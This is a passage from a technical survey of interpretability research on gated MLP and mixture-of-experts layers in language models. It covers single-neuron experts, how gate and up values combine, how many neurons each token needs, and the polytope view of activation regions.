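A fixed number of experts per layer may be part of the problem. Zhao and colleagues found that specialized neurons were more common in the middle layers, while neurons in the first and last layers were active more evenly across tasks. *Spectral-MoE* learns how many experts to use in each layer and keeps the total per token constant.

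### Experts with a single neuron

Instead of grouping neurons, we can make the router choose among them individually. He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, built such a layer, called PEER, with more than a million experts that each contain one neuron. Expert i computes

eᵢ(x) = a(uᵢ·x) zᵢ

where uᵢ is its input vector and zᵢ its output vector. The layer multiplies this by a softmax weight from a separate router, so two quantities that depend on the input control each neuron.

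Scoring a million neurons for every token would normally cancel out the computation saved by running only a few of them. *Mixture of A Million Experts* avoids this by giving each single-neuron expert a key made of two halves, taken from two lists of 1,024 half-keys. The possible pairs give 1,048,576 experts. The router turns the input into a query, splits it in two and compares each half with one list. A key's score is the sum of its two half-scores, so the 16 best keys must combine halves from the top 16 of each list. For each query, the router therefore makes 2,048 comparisons with half-keys and then ranks 256 sums. Eight separate queries select 16 neurons each, for up to 128 neurons per token.

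If each query selected only one neuron, that neuron's softmax weight would be 1, and the layer would be an ordinary MLP made of the retrieved neurons. PEER thus literally selects a subnetwork. Unlike gate vectors, its keys cannot point in arbitrary directions, because experts share half-keys. "Mixture of A Million Experts" notes that the design could also use gated neurons as experts.

"Mixture of A Million Experts" replaced the MLP in the middle block of a transformer and compared designs at equal training compute. At the larger budget, perplexity on web text was 18.31 for the dense model, 17.12 for an MoE with 128 full-size experts and 16.45 for PEER. In another set of runs, enlarging PEER's pool from about 16,000 neurons to a million, with the number of active ones fixed, lowered perplexity from 23.47 to 20.64. Nearly every neuron in the largest pool was used at least once.

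Oldfield and colleagues argue for units larger than neurons when the goal is to interpret an existing MLP. If only K neurons are active, the output lies in a space of at most K dimensions, which limits how well a sparse layer can imitate a dense one. In their replacement layer, each expert maps the full hidden vector linearly to the output. The experts share one output matrix, and each rescales the output's coordinates by its own learned factors, so an expert can have full rank while adding few parameters. Across four language models, these layers imitated the original MLPs more accurately than sparse layers built from neurons, and did about as well on tests of whether their units matched recognizable concepts.

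### Selection at two levels

Current MoE models usually have SwiGLU experts, so they select twice. The router first chooses the experts, and the gates then scale the neurons inside them. If neuron j of expert i has gate vector wᵢⱼ, up vector vᵢⱼ and down vector dᵢⱼ, the effective matrix is

M(x) = Σ pᵢ(x) SiLU(wᵢⱼ·x) dᵢⱼvᵢⱼᵀ, summed over the selected experts i and their neurons j

Even within the selected experts, Cheng and colleagues could drop up to 60% of the neurons with little loss.

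Cheng and colleagues then trained models that make the second selection strict as well. After the router chooses an expert, the layer keeps only the neurons with the largest absolute gate values. A 925-million-parameter model that used half the neurons in each chosen expert scored 48.1% on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, compared with 47.8% for an ordinary MoE. A version that kept half the neurons at random scored 37.9%. Gate values therefore identify useful neurons even within the experts the router has chosen.

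The two selections are not independent. Li, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts*, found that an expert's gate vectors come to point partly along its router vector or partly against it. Let r̂ be the router vector scaled to length 1. A gate pre-activation then splits into two terms:

w·x = (w·r̂)(r̂·x) + w⊥·x⊥

where w⊥ and x⊥ are the parts of w and x perpendicular to r̂. The router favors tokens for which r̂·x is large. The first term therefore pushes the gate open if w points along the router vector, and closed if it points the other way. The push grows with the router's score, which Li and colleagues treat as its confidence. In effect, the router supplies the bias that gated MLPs usually lack.

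For example, a normalized input of 512 numbers has a length of about 22.6. Li and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity of 0.15 between routed tokens and the router vector in one layer. If the input had that similarity, a gate vector of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.3 to the router vector would get a shift of about 1.0. If the rest of the input pointed in a random direction, it would typically move the pre-activation by about 0.9 either way.

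In seven training runs of an eight-layer model, the average similarity between gate and router vectors reached 0.2 to 0.4 within a few hundred steps. It later weakened, and in one of the two layers shown it became consistently negative. The strongest shifts stayed well away from zero in both directions. Some gates may therefore be open for nearly every token their expert receives, in which case they add no further selection after routing. Counting open gates inside an expert would then wrongly attribute the router's selection to those gates.

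Li and colleagues also built a layer that uses the router score to make each SiLU gate sharper or softer. It improved average benchmark scores in models with 8 to 28 layers, which suggests that the router score is useful for performance. However, the alignment they measured appeared in models trained without this layer.

### Whether experts are easier to interpret

An expert that handles only some of the text might need fewer polysemantic neurons. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) tested this on 12 models with 58 concepts, including parts of speech, LaTeX and code. For each concept, they picked the k neurons whose average activations differed most between examples with and without it, and trained a linear classifier on those neurons alone. If the classifier works well with k = 1, a single neuron tracks the concept closely.

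MoE experts did better than dense MLPs, and the gap was widest with a single neuron. Models with sparser routing also did better. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs about 6% of its experts per token, scored higher than Mixtral, which runs 25%. OLMoE, with about 1 billion active parameters, beat the dense OLMo 7B, so having more active parameters did not explain the result.

The test favors MoE models even if their neurons are no cleaner. Herbst and colleagues reported the best expert in the best layer for each concept, and a model with dozens of experts per layer has many more chances to produce a high score. Sparser models often have more experts, so the same problem affects the trend with sparsity.

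They also tested each expert only on tokens the router sent to it. If nine out of ten of those tokens are positive examples, a classifier that always predicts positive gets an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 0.95. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the two models in the OLMo comparison had different training data. The results are encouraging, but they do not isolate the effect of routing on individual neurons.

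Herbst and colleagues then treated whole experts as units. They found the passages in which an expert added the largest vector to the residual stream and asked a language model to describe the expert's role. A second language model used the description to distinguish passages where that expert was active from passages where other experts were. Its F1 score was above 0.8 for most descriptions. One OLMoE expert closes LaTeX brackets, and an expert in another model continues phrases after words such as "and" and "or".

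Herbst and colleagues tested the descriptions on new text by writing prompts for 30 OLMoE experts, each with a word that should activate the expert and a word that it should make more likely. In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the predicted word. On prompts written for other experts, 80% of the time it did not run. Herbst and colleagues call this causal evidence, but measuring an expert's direct contribution gives weaker evidence than removing the expert and observing the change. The descriptions also come from the passages with the strongest effects, so they may leave out what an expert does the rest of the time.

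They conclude that experts perform narrow tasks instead of covering broad subjects. Part of their evidence is that late-layer experts look more specialized when the vocabulary is sorted into 5,000 clusters than when it is sorted into 10. But their measure, Jensen-Shannon divergence, can never rise when clusters merge, so finer clusters would tend to give higher scores anyway. The individual examples support the claim better.

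Routing can depend on a token's meaning as well as on the token itself. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts selected for the word "bank" differed between a passage about rivers and one about finance. The few shared experts mostly handled grammatical words.

Cleaner experts would not necessarily mean that the whole model is easier to understand, because the computation can move elsewhere. Smithline and Mascioli (2026), in *Sparsity Moves Computation*, trained one-layer transformers to add 7 to three-digit numbers. The dense and MoE versions both reached 100% accuracy. When Smithline and Mascioli then removed the MLP or MoE layer, these fractions of the output digits were still correct:

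| Layer removed | Digits still correct |
|---|---|
| Dense MLP | 11.9% |
| Narrow MLP, as wide as one expert | 23.7% |
| MoE, learned router | 44.3% |
| MoE, random router frozen from the start | 49.1% |

Attention had learned more of the addition in the models with experts. The narrow MLP shows that part of this shift toward attention came from giving each token fewer neurons. The rest came from dividing tokens among experts, and learning the router had no measurable further effect. The shift was much smaller for addition modulo 113, where accuracy without the layer was 7.5% for the MoE and 1.3% for the dense model. It did not appear in this test on a counting task.

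These models are tiny, and large ones may divide computation between attention and experts differently. But the result complicates comparisons like that of Herbst and colleagues. If attention does more of the computation in an MoE model, the experts' neurons could be simpler because the experts have less to compute. Repeating the neuron tests on models with frozen random routers would help separate the effect of sparsity from that of learned specialization.

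Smithline and Mascioli also found that gating made single neurons harder to interpret. In plain MLPs trained on modular addition, individual neurons tend to respond to particular frequencies of the input numbers. Neurons in gated MLPs were less concentrated on one frequency, although combinations of neurons showed the same structure. In an MoE layer with SwiGLU experts, sparse routing and gating may therefore have opposite effects on how easy single neurons are to interpret.

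## How far trained gates behave like switches

A perfect switch would either remove a neuron completely, as a router removes an unselected expert, or pass its up value through at a fixed strength. SwiGLU and GEGLU gates can still pass a small signal when closed, and they scale the up value by varying amounts when open. Their formulas don't determine whether a trained model depends on either property, so researchers have recorded gate and up values on real text and altered them inside trained models.

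### Four combinations of signs

The gate pre-activation and the up value can each be positive or negative, so a gated neuron has four cases. In a SwiGLU layer they are:

| Gate pre-activation | Up value | Neuron activation | Effect on the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, no limit | Adds the down vector |
| Positive | Negative | Negative, no limit | Subtracts the down vector |
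| Negative | Positive | Negative, at most 0.28 times the up value in size | Subtracts the down vector, usually weakly |
| Negative | Negative | Positive, at most 0.28 times the up value in size | Adds the down vector, usually weakly |

The factor 0.28 is the size of SiLU's minimum value, which is about −0.28. For GELU, the factor is about 0.17. This bound limits a closed gate's value but not the up value, so a neuron with a closed gate can still contribute a lot. For example, a gate pre-activation of −1.28 and an up value of −10 give an activation of about 2.8, while a gate pre-activation of 2 and an up value of 1 give only 1.76.

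Most tools for inspecting neurons list the passages on which a neuron's activation is largest. A gated neuron's activation is a product, which is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative. Such a list therefore mixes two cases, and the open-gate examples crowd out the others because they are stronger. Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, instead sort the examples into the four possible sign combinations. They ran OLMo-7B-0424, a SwiGLU model with public training data, on about 20 million tokens from a public training corpus. For every neuron, they counted how often each combination occurred and kept the strongest examples of each.

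One example is neuron 9634 in the last layer. Its down vector points in the direction that makes the word "again" more likely, while its gate and up vectors both point roughly the opposite way. The gate and up vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.72, so their dot products with an input should usually have the same sign. For inputs in random directions, the signs would agree about 75% of the time.

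On real text, the gate and up values had the same sign on at most 32% of tokens. On 67.7% of tokens the gate was open and the up value was negative, so the neuron was subtracting the "again" direction. Inputs to a late layer clearly don't point in random directions, so sign frequencies have to be measured by running the model.

The next token in the strongest of these examples was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later". In their earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the neuron may keep the model from predicting "again" where one of these similar words belongs.

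The clearest pattern appeared with the gate closed. On 17.34% of tokens, both the gate pre-activation and the up value were negative, and the strongest examples were often tokens such as "once", where "again" would be a natural continuation. There the neuron adds some of the "again" direction, which reinforces a prediction the model has already started to make. Gerstner and Schütze found no obvious pattern in the two cases with a positive up value. A list of the largest positive activations would therefore have included the uninformative open-gate examples and left out the closed-gate ones.

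This is one neuron, and the account of its function comes from its weights and examples. A stronger test would be to remove the neuron's closed-gate activations and check whether "again" becomes less likely.

The sign of a neuron's activation also matters when interpreting its down vector. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely in text about the password cracker John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. Whenever this neuron's gate is open, its activation is negative, so it writes the reverse of its down vector. Someone who looked up the words that the down vector promotes would get the neuron's strongest effect backwards.

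### How the three vectors line up

In their earlier paper, Gerstner and Schütze used only the weights to classify every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. The classes depend on the down vector's cosine similarity with the up vector and with the gate vector, with a cutoff of 0.5. For the gate vector, only the absolute value of the similarity counts, because the sign of a down vector has no meaning by itself.

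| Class | Up and down vectors | Gate and down vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Similar | Aligned |
| Conditional enrichment | Similar | Not aligned |
| Depletion | Opposite | Aligned |
| Conditional depletion | Opposite | Not aligned |
| Proportional change | Neither | Aligned |
| Orthogonal output | Neither | Not aligned |

Conditional enrichment fits the switch reading best, because the neuron applies a linear operation to one feature when a condition on another feature holds. For example, the up and down vectors might both represent the word "review", while the gate vector represents a prediction that the next word is a verb. When the model predicts a verb, the gate opens and the neuron strengthens the residual stream's existing component along the "review" direction, whether that component is positive or negative. Otherwise, the neuron has little effect.

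In Llama 3.2 3B, about 25% of neurons write along a direction that they also read, which puts them in one of the first five classes. More than 80% of these neurons belong to the conditional enrichment class, so it covers at least a fifth of the model's neurons. In layers 7 to 11, the share of neurons in the first five classes reaches 50%. Conditional enrichment dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models. Towards the end of every model, the median similarity between up and down vectors turns negative, and neurons are more likely to weaken the directions they detect.

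The cutoff of 0.5 is strict, since it is far above what chance would produce. Llama 3.2 3B represents each token with 3,072 numbers, and two random vectors of that length typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, ignoring sign. Many neurons in the orthogonal output class still have similarities well away from zero, and Gerstner and Schütze found no cluster of neurons for which both similarities were near zero. So relations between what a neuron reads and what it writes are more common than the 25% figure suggests.

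The classes describe what a neuron does when its gate is open. When the gate is slightly closed, the effect reverses, so a conditional enrichment neuron weakens the direction it would otherwise strengthen. Using the counts from OLMo, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's up-down similarity and how often its gate is open, so neurons that strengthen what they detect tend to have gates that open less often.

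### Double checking

In most neurons of the 12 models, the gate and up vectors are nearly orthogonal, but they can still measure related things. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons in which both vectors test for the same concept using different evidence, which they call double checking.

One such neuron, in layer 28 of OLMo-7B, promotes the word "well". Its gate and up vectors both respond to signs that "well" is coming, and its strongest activation in the sample was on "Oh" in a passage that continued "Oh, well". Another neuron promotes "these" when the model seems about to predict a word such as "today" or "nowadays", where "these days" would also fit. Its gate and up vectors both respond to such words and to the absence of "these".

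Orthogonal vectors can share a concept because each can be partly aligned with a third vector that represents it. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthogonal, but both have a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with (1, 1). Suppose (1, 1) represents the concept, (1, 0) is the gate vector and (0, 1) is the up vector. The gate is open and the activation is positive only in the quarter of the plane where both coordinates are positive. If both vectors were (1, 0), this would happen on half the plane. Separate gate and up directions therefore make the neuron more selective, and Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this may be why such neurons are so common.

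The other three quarters of the plane are not silent, however:

| Input | Gate value | Up value | Neuron activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 1.76 | 2 | 3.52 |
| (2, −2) | 1.76 | −2 | −3.52 |
| (−2, 2) | −0.24 | 2 | −0.48 |
| (−2, −2) | −0.24 | −2 | 0.48 |

When an input has a positive dot product with the gate vector and a negative one with the up vector, the neuron subtracts its down vector as strongly as it would add it if the second product were positive and the same size. A neuron whose gate and up vectors are both (1, 0) never subtracts, because its activation is the square of the first coordinate times a sigmoid, which is never negative. Double checking therefore gives a clean detector only if inputs with conflicting signs are rare or subtracting is the right response to them.

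It is hard to tell how common double checking is. Gerstner and Schütze write that many neurons do it, but their examples are a few neurons from the last few layers that they expected to be easy to interpret. Near-orthogonal gate and up vectors don't settle the question either, since unrelated vectors would also be nearly orthogonal in a space of thousands of dimensions. Counting the neurons that double check would require testing whether each neuron's two vectors respond to a shared concept.

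Where double checking occurs, it weakens the case for treating the gate as a switch. In a double-checking neuron, the gate and the up value both measure evidence for the same concept, whereas in the "review" example they serve different functions. Exchanging a double-checking neuron's gate and up vectors would leave its main use much the same, so calling one of them the switch is almost as arbitrary as it is in a bilinear layer.

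### Closed gates that carry grammar

The "again" neuron suggests that closed gates can be useful. Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax*, tested this with an intervention on whole models. To find neurons whose gate pre-activations have an unusual distribution, they collected each neuron's pre-activations on ordinary text, rescaled them to mean 0 and variance 1, and computed the Wasserstein distance to a standard normal distribution. This distance measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into the other.

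The neurons with the largest distances, called Wasserstein neurons, tend to give very different pre-activations to inputs that are close together. In models with SiLU or GELU, the irregular part of the distribution of these neurons' pre-activations lies mostly below zero, where a ReLU would output zero.

The intervention replaces the gate pre-activation g with max(g, 0) in about the top 1% of neurons in each layer. Since SiLU(0) = 0, a closed gate then sets its neuron's output to exactly zero, as an ideal switch would, while an open gate works as before. If closed gates contributed nothing of value, the model would hardly change.

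Treating 2% of the neurons in this way doubled perplexity in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and treating 5% doubled it in Qwen3 8B. Treating the same number of random neurons had a far smaller effect. Kong and colleagues also treated the neurons with the most normal distributions. They had to treat about 20% of all neurons in Qwen, 35% in Llama and 50% in Mistral to raise perplexity as much as treating 1% of Wasserstein neurons did.

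These matched groups served as controls on two grammar tests, BLiMP and TSE, which measure how often the model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Perplexity rose by similar amounts across the groups, but only the intervention on Wasserstein neurons caused large drops in accuracy.

Llama showed the opposite pattern on eight benchmarks of reasoning and comprehension, where error rose by about 11 percentage points in the control and about 4 after the intervention on the Wasserstein neurons. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, where the increases were 2 and 5 points, respectively. Each intervention did more harm than the other to a different set of abilities, so a general loss of quality cannot explain both results. Mistral and Qwen also showed grammar-related damage, with some differences between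 the models.

In Llama, the additional errors fell on determiners, auxiliary verbs, particles and punctuation, not on nouns, main verbs or adjectives. The early layers had the largest effect. Intervening in only the first four raised error by 20% on negative polarity items, words such as "ever" that need a negation or similar context.

Closed gates can carry this information because SiLU is not flat below zero. A pre-activation of −1 gives a gate value of −0.27, and one of −5 gives −0.03, so the same up value has eight times the effect in the first case. Kong and colleagues examined one neuron in Pythia 1.4B, a model with plain GELU MLPs, and ranked pairs of tokens by the difference between the neuron's outputs divided by the distance between the inputs. In eight of the top ten pairs, both pre-activations were negative, so a gate pattern would have a 0 for both tokens. Most of the ten pairs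 involved grammatical words, such as "for" and "the".

Setting closed gates to zero removes both the information in their values and their average contribution, which later layers may depend on, so a change in the model's output could come from either loss. Replacing the values with their average would separate the two effects.

In the controls, silencing the closed gates of a random 1% of neurons had little effect, and in Mistral it took half of all neurons to match the damage from 1% of Wasserstein neurons. The typical closed gate is therefore much closer to a switch than the gates that Kong and colleagues selected.

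In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire removed weak activations from a larger model, a mixture of experts. They found that restoring "double-negative" activations, in which the gate pre-activation and the up value are both negative, recovered reasoning. The "again" neuron's response to "once" is an activation of this kind. Double-negative activations tend to be small, so a method that keeps only the largest activations will often discard some that the model needs.

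### How much the size of an open gate matters

If a gate were an ideal switch, only whether it is open would matter. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* tests this by changing the gate function of trained SwiGLU models for large positive pre-activations, the "positive tail" of the title. The changes apply only during evaluation, so the weights cannot adapt. One version caps the gate value, a second reduces it smoothly, and a third removes the tail. The table gives the increase in validation loss, averaged over three training runs at each size.

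| Change to the positive tail | 9 million parameters | 30 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Cap | 0.032 | 0.122 |
| Smooth reduction | 0.093 | 0.303 |
| Removal | 0.403 | 0.960 |

The cap is the most informative of the three, because a capped gate stays open and loses only how far it was open beyond the cap. In the larger model, capping raised loss by 3.4% from 3.554, so the size of the gate value does matter. Removing the tail raised loss by 27%, about eight times as much, so most of the damage from removal comes from shutting these gates rather than from losing their exact values.

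The models' gate values are also very unequal. In the 30-million-parameter model, 5% of gate pre-activations were above 0.88, but the neurons involved supplied 55% of the sum of all squared neuron activations. In the smaller model, the figures were 2.7% and 49%. Counting every positive gate as open groups these few gates with many that are barely above zero.

In a second experiment, models trained from scratch used a different gate function, a multiple of tanh(g)·sech(g). It peaks at g ≈ 0.88 and then falls back towards zero, so a very large pre-activation nearly closes the gate. The function is also antisymmetric, so reversing the sign of the pre-activation reverses the sign of the gate value without changing its size. For these models, it makes no sense to call positive gates open and negative ones closed. Even so, their final loss was within about 0.1% of SwiGLU's in each comparison, slightly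 lower at 9 million parameters and slightly higher at 30 million.

This agrees with Shazeer's results for bilinear layers and with the TinyLlama experiment, in which a model learned to work without its switches. Several gate shapes evidently work about equally well in training, but a trained model depends on the one it was trained with. The models here are hundreds of times smaller than Llama 3.1 8B. Each intervention did more damage at 30 million parameters than at 9 million, so a large model could be even more sensitive.

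### Which neurons count as active

A SwiGLU gate value is exactly zero only when the pre-activation is zero, which almost never happens. Counting the neurons active on an input therefore requires a cutoff, and the count depends on what the cutoff applies to.

The question was easier to answer for ReLU models, because researchers could count the zeros. Zhang and colleagues' T5 results date from that period. *Prox* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes two later approaches. Some groups replaced the activation functions of newer models with ReLU and trained them further to restore the zeros. Others kept SwiGLU and skipped the neurons with the smallest values on each token, accepting some error.

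Methods of the latter sort differ in which value they use. One, called CATS, ranks neurons by gate value, and another, COUNTDOWN, by up value. It is also possible to rank them by the full neuron activation. Four made-up neurons show how much the choice matters:

| Neuron | Gate pre-activation | Gate value | Up value | Neuron activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2.86 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.31 | 8 | 2.49 |
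| C | −1 | −0.27 | −6 | 1.61 |
| D | −6 | −0.01 | 9 | −0.13 |

If we keep two neurons, ranking by the size of the gate value selects A and B, ranking by up value selects B and D, and ranking by neuron activation selects B and C. A rule based on the sign of the gate pre-activation would keep A, whose up value is close to zero, and drop C, which makes the second-largest contribution.

The full activation is the natural choice for deciding which neurons to drop, because it multiplies the down vector. To measure how well this could work, Liu and colleagues computed every activation exactly, then dropped the smallest 70% in each layer. Perplexity rose by less than 3% in most of the models they tested. They found that the activations cluster tightly around zero, so most neurons contribute very little to any one token. Methods based on only the gate value or only the up value lost much more quality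 at high sparsity.

Even the full activation has an arbitrary scale. Doubling a neuron's up vector and halving its down vector doesn't change the layer's output, but it doubles the activation and moves the neuron up the ranking. Multiplying each activation by the length of the neuron's down vector would remove this dependence and give the size of the neuron's contribution to the output.

Ranking the neurons exactly saves no computation because it requires both projections in full. Liu and colleagues' method, *Prox*, estimates the ranking from the largest entries of the input and rounded copies of the gate and up weights, then computes the selected neurons exactly. In one layer of Qwen3 8B, neurons selected using only the largest input entries overlapped with the exact selection by about 82%. Removing 70% of the MLP computation made text generation up to twice as fast.

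An approximation of the input can thus be used to predict fairly well which neurons will matter. But the prediction uses the up projection as well as the gate projection, which fits poorly with the idea that the gates alone select the subnetwork. This evidence suggests that the selection depends on the product of the two.

### How many neurons an input needs

In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with SwiGLU experts, the experts chosen by the router for each token have a total of 4,096 neurons per layer. Tigges and colleagues found that keeping only the 320 with the strongest activations and setting the other 92.2% to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They also found that most of a neuron's influence on later computation came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

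A 2.9% rise in loss is a looser standard than a 3% rise in perplexity, because perplexity is the exponential of loss. If a model's loss is 2.0, a 2.9% rise adds 0.058 and raises perplexity by about 6%. The result from Tigges and colleagues therefore allows roughly twice the rise in perplexity that Liu and colleagues saw in most models, so the two percentages of neurons are not directly comparable.

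The 92.2% also excludes the model's shared expert, which processes every token and which the experiment left untouched. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the count with the shared expert included and found that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. This matches a shared expert of 512 neurons, since 320 + 512 is 832, or about 18% of 4,608. With all the active neurons in a single ranking, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9%. The model is therefore still sparse, but less so than the 92.2% suggests.

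When inneratom-ai applied the 2.9% limit to 23 open models (17 dense and six mixture-of-experts) with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons in all four dense families. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

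The other families show the same rise, but over narrower ranges of size, so the last column of the table gives each family's approximate rise per tenfold increase in parameters.

| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Rise | Rise per tenfold increase in size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× | 4.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× | 3.7× |
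| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× | 2.7× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× | 1.7× |

Much of the difference between the twentyfold rise in Gemma and the 1.4-fold rise in Granite comes from the model sizes compared. The rates of increase still differ, and with only four families it is unclear why.

It is also hard to judge how selective neurons are in mixture-of-experts models. inneratom-ai found that an expert neuron's strongest activations fall on unusually few distinct tokens, but only when measured only on the tokens that the router sends to that expert. In two models, sorting the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead of the router made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the inputs beforehand. This may not hold for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where routing depends much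 less on token identity.

Whether the dense models count as sparse depends on the purpose. The share of neurons matters for saving computation, and it improves with size. But 286,000 neurons are far too many for a person to inspect when trying to follow the computation on one token, and larger models make this harder. A particular behavior may depend on only a few of these neurons, but the 2.9% limit applies to the model's predictions in general.

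For the effective matrix, it is useful to compare the number of kept neurons with the width of the residual stream, which is 640 in the smallest Gemma 3 model and 5,376 in the largest. The small model keeps about 780 neurons per layer and the large one about 4,600, or 1.2 and 0.9 for each dimension of the residual stream. The number needed per dimension therefore falls only slightly with model size. Dropping most of the neurons also does not force a layer to act on only a few directions of its input. With 78.5% of its neurons removed, a layer of the largest model can still have an effective matrix with a rank of about 4,600 out of a possible 5,376.

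## The whole gate pattern as the unit of analysis

Instead of following thousands of active neurons one by one, we could treat the full list of open and closed gates as a single object, give it a name and describe what the model does when it occurs. This would work if three premises held:

1. The gate pattern fixes the computation.
2. Inputs with similar patterns undergo similar computations.
3. Patterns recur often enough for us to catalog them.

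The gate pattern determines the computation in a plain ReLU network, but in a ReGLU layer it determines only which neurons contribute to the output. In a SwiGLU layer, even neurons with closed gates affect the output. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) examines this effect in gated language models. The argument therefore applies most directly to ReLU networks, and its best-known version mostly assumes them.

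### The polytope lens

Black and colleagues proposed patterns to replace, or at least correct, the view that a feature is a direction. On that view, a vector's direction determines which feature is present, and its length along that direction determines how strongly. Polysemantic neurons are one reason to hold this view, because combining several neurons into a direction often separates their meanings. For example, one neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both dog noses and metal poles, and one in GPT-2 Medium responds to both commas in lists and adjectives such as "small" and "tired".

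Black and colleagues see difficulties with explaining a network by its directions alone. A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that represents more than n features must let some of them overlap. Overlapping features partly activate each other, and the network relies on its activation functions to suppress this interference. Suppose one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another responds to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. A "car" neuron in the next layer can have a threshold that it reaches only when both are active, so a cat ear alone doesn't activate it. An explanation that lists only directions leaves out this threshold and so can't account for the car neuron staying inactive.

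The other difficulty with the direction view is scale. Doubling a hidden vector in a linear network doubles every output and leaves the predicted class unchanged. But when Black and colleagues scaled up InceptionV1's hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, the prediction changed to cheetah. A direction therefore keeps its meaning only over some range of lengths, and the direction view gives no way to find that range.

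Black and colleagues instead start from the activation regions of a ReLU network, which they call polytopes. A region's "spline code" is its activation pattern over a chosen run of layers, and the Hamming distance between two codes is the number of places where they differ. Neighboring regions differ in one neuron, so Black and colleagues expect the regions' affine maps to be similar unless some weights are unusually large. A feature would then be a group of nearby regions that treat their inputs similarly.

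Sharkey, a co-author, later conceded in an online discussion that the difference between neighbors can be arbitrarily large if the weights are unbounded. The expectation that similar codes mean similar computations is a claim about typical trained weights, and it needs testing.

### Clusters and boundaries

Black and colleagues predicted that small groups of regions would have a single meaning, that boundaries would be denser between different kinds of input than within one kind, and that crossing a dense band of boundaries would change a direction's meaning.

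To test for single meanings, they clustered activations with HDBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points. In both InceptionV1 and GPT-2 Small, most clusters appeared to have one meaning. They then clustered the spline codes, which record only whether each neuron is on, and again found recognizable groups. A cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and clusters in later layers contained phrases for groups of patients in medical trials, references to figures and tables, decimal points, and spans of time.

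Black and colleagues also found evidence against a stronger version of the hypothesis, which predicts that even well-chosen directions are polysemantic because they cross many regions with different meanings. They extracted 64 directions from layer 4 of GPT-2 Small with a standard factorization method and compared them with the clusters. The directions were largely monosemantic, as were those they found in InceptionV1.

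In the boundary test, Black and colleagues took pairs of images and divided the Hamming distance between their codes by the ordinary distance between their activation vectors, which gives the number of boundaries per unit of distance. In the trained InceptionV1, boundaries were sparser between images of the same class than between images of different classes. The difference was small but far beyond chance, and it grew in layers closer to the output. An untrained network did not show it. Training therefore makes the placement of boundaries reflect meaning, but only slightly.

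The prediction about scale mostly failed. When Black and colleagues scaled a hidden vector up or down, boundaries were densest about halfway between the origin and the original vector, even when the vector was random noise. Many changes in the predicted class happened at large scales, where boundaries were sparse. They conclude that boundaries mark at most the lower end of the range of scales over which a direction keeps its meaning.

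### Regions without training

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that every ReLU network has such regions, even one with random weights, so their existence is not evidence that they are a good unit for explaining what a network has learned. He also rejected the suggestion that the direction view treats networks as linear. He argued that directions can be meaningful both before and after a nonlinear step, and that the circuit to explain is how that step turns one set of directions into another.

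Nanda's more specific doubt was that clusters of whole vectors are unsurprising, since we would expect a trained model to give similar inputs similar vectors. Better evidence would be to project the inputs onto one polysemantic direction and find that different ranges of values have different meanings. Sharkey explained that the GPT-2 experiment had clustered the entire 3,072-dimensional hidden vector.

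Simple geometry supports Nanda's doubt. If gate vectors point in random directions, two inputs separated by an angle θ fall on opposite sides of a given gate's boundary with probability θ/180°. Inputs with a cosine similarity of 0.9 are about 26° apart, so about 14% of random gates will differ between them. The Hamming distance between two inputs' gate patterns therefore estimates the angle between the inputs, and clustering the patterns recovers the clusters in the inputs, even when the gates are random. Black and colleagues ran the boundary test on an untrained network too. The clusters need the same control, as well as a comparison with clusters of the vectors that enter the layer.

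Sharkey replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions, and that the regions matter only for what a linear model cannot explain. But because every layer is nonlinear, an explanation has to account for the regions at some point. Nanda had also pointed out that transformers rescale the residual stream before each layer, which would seem to favor directions. Sharkey agreed that it might, and noted that if all the boundaries between regions pass through the origin, "polytopes will essentially be directions".

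This is true of the usual SwiGLU layer, which has no biases. GPT-2's MLPs do have biases, but *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* reaches a similar result for them. LayerNorm gives every vector the same length, so the direction of the residual vector determines its region. The title uses "monosemantic" unusually, to mean that all vectors in one direction get the same affine map.

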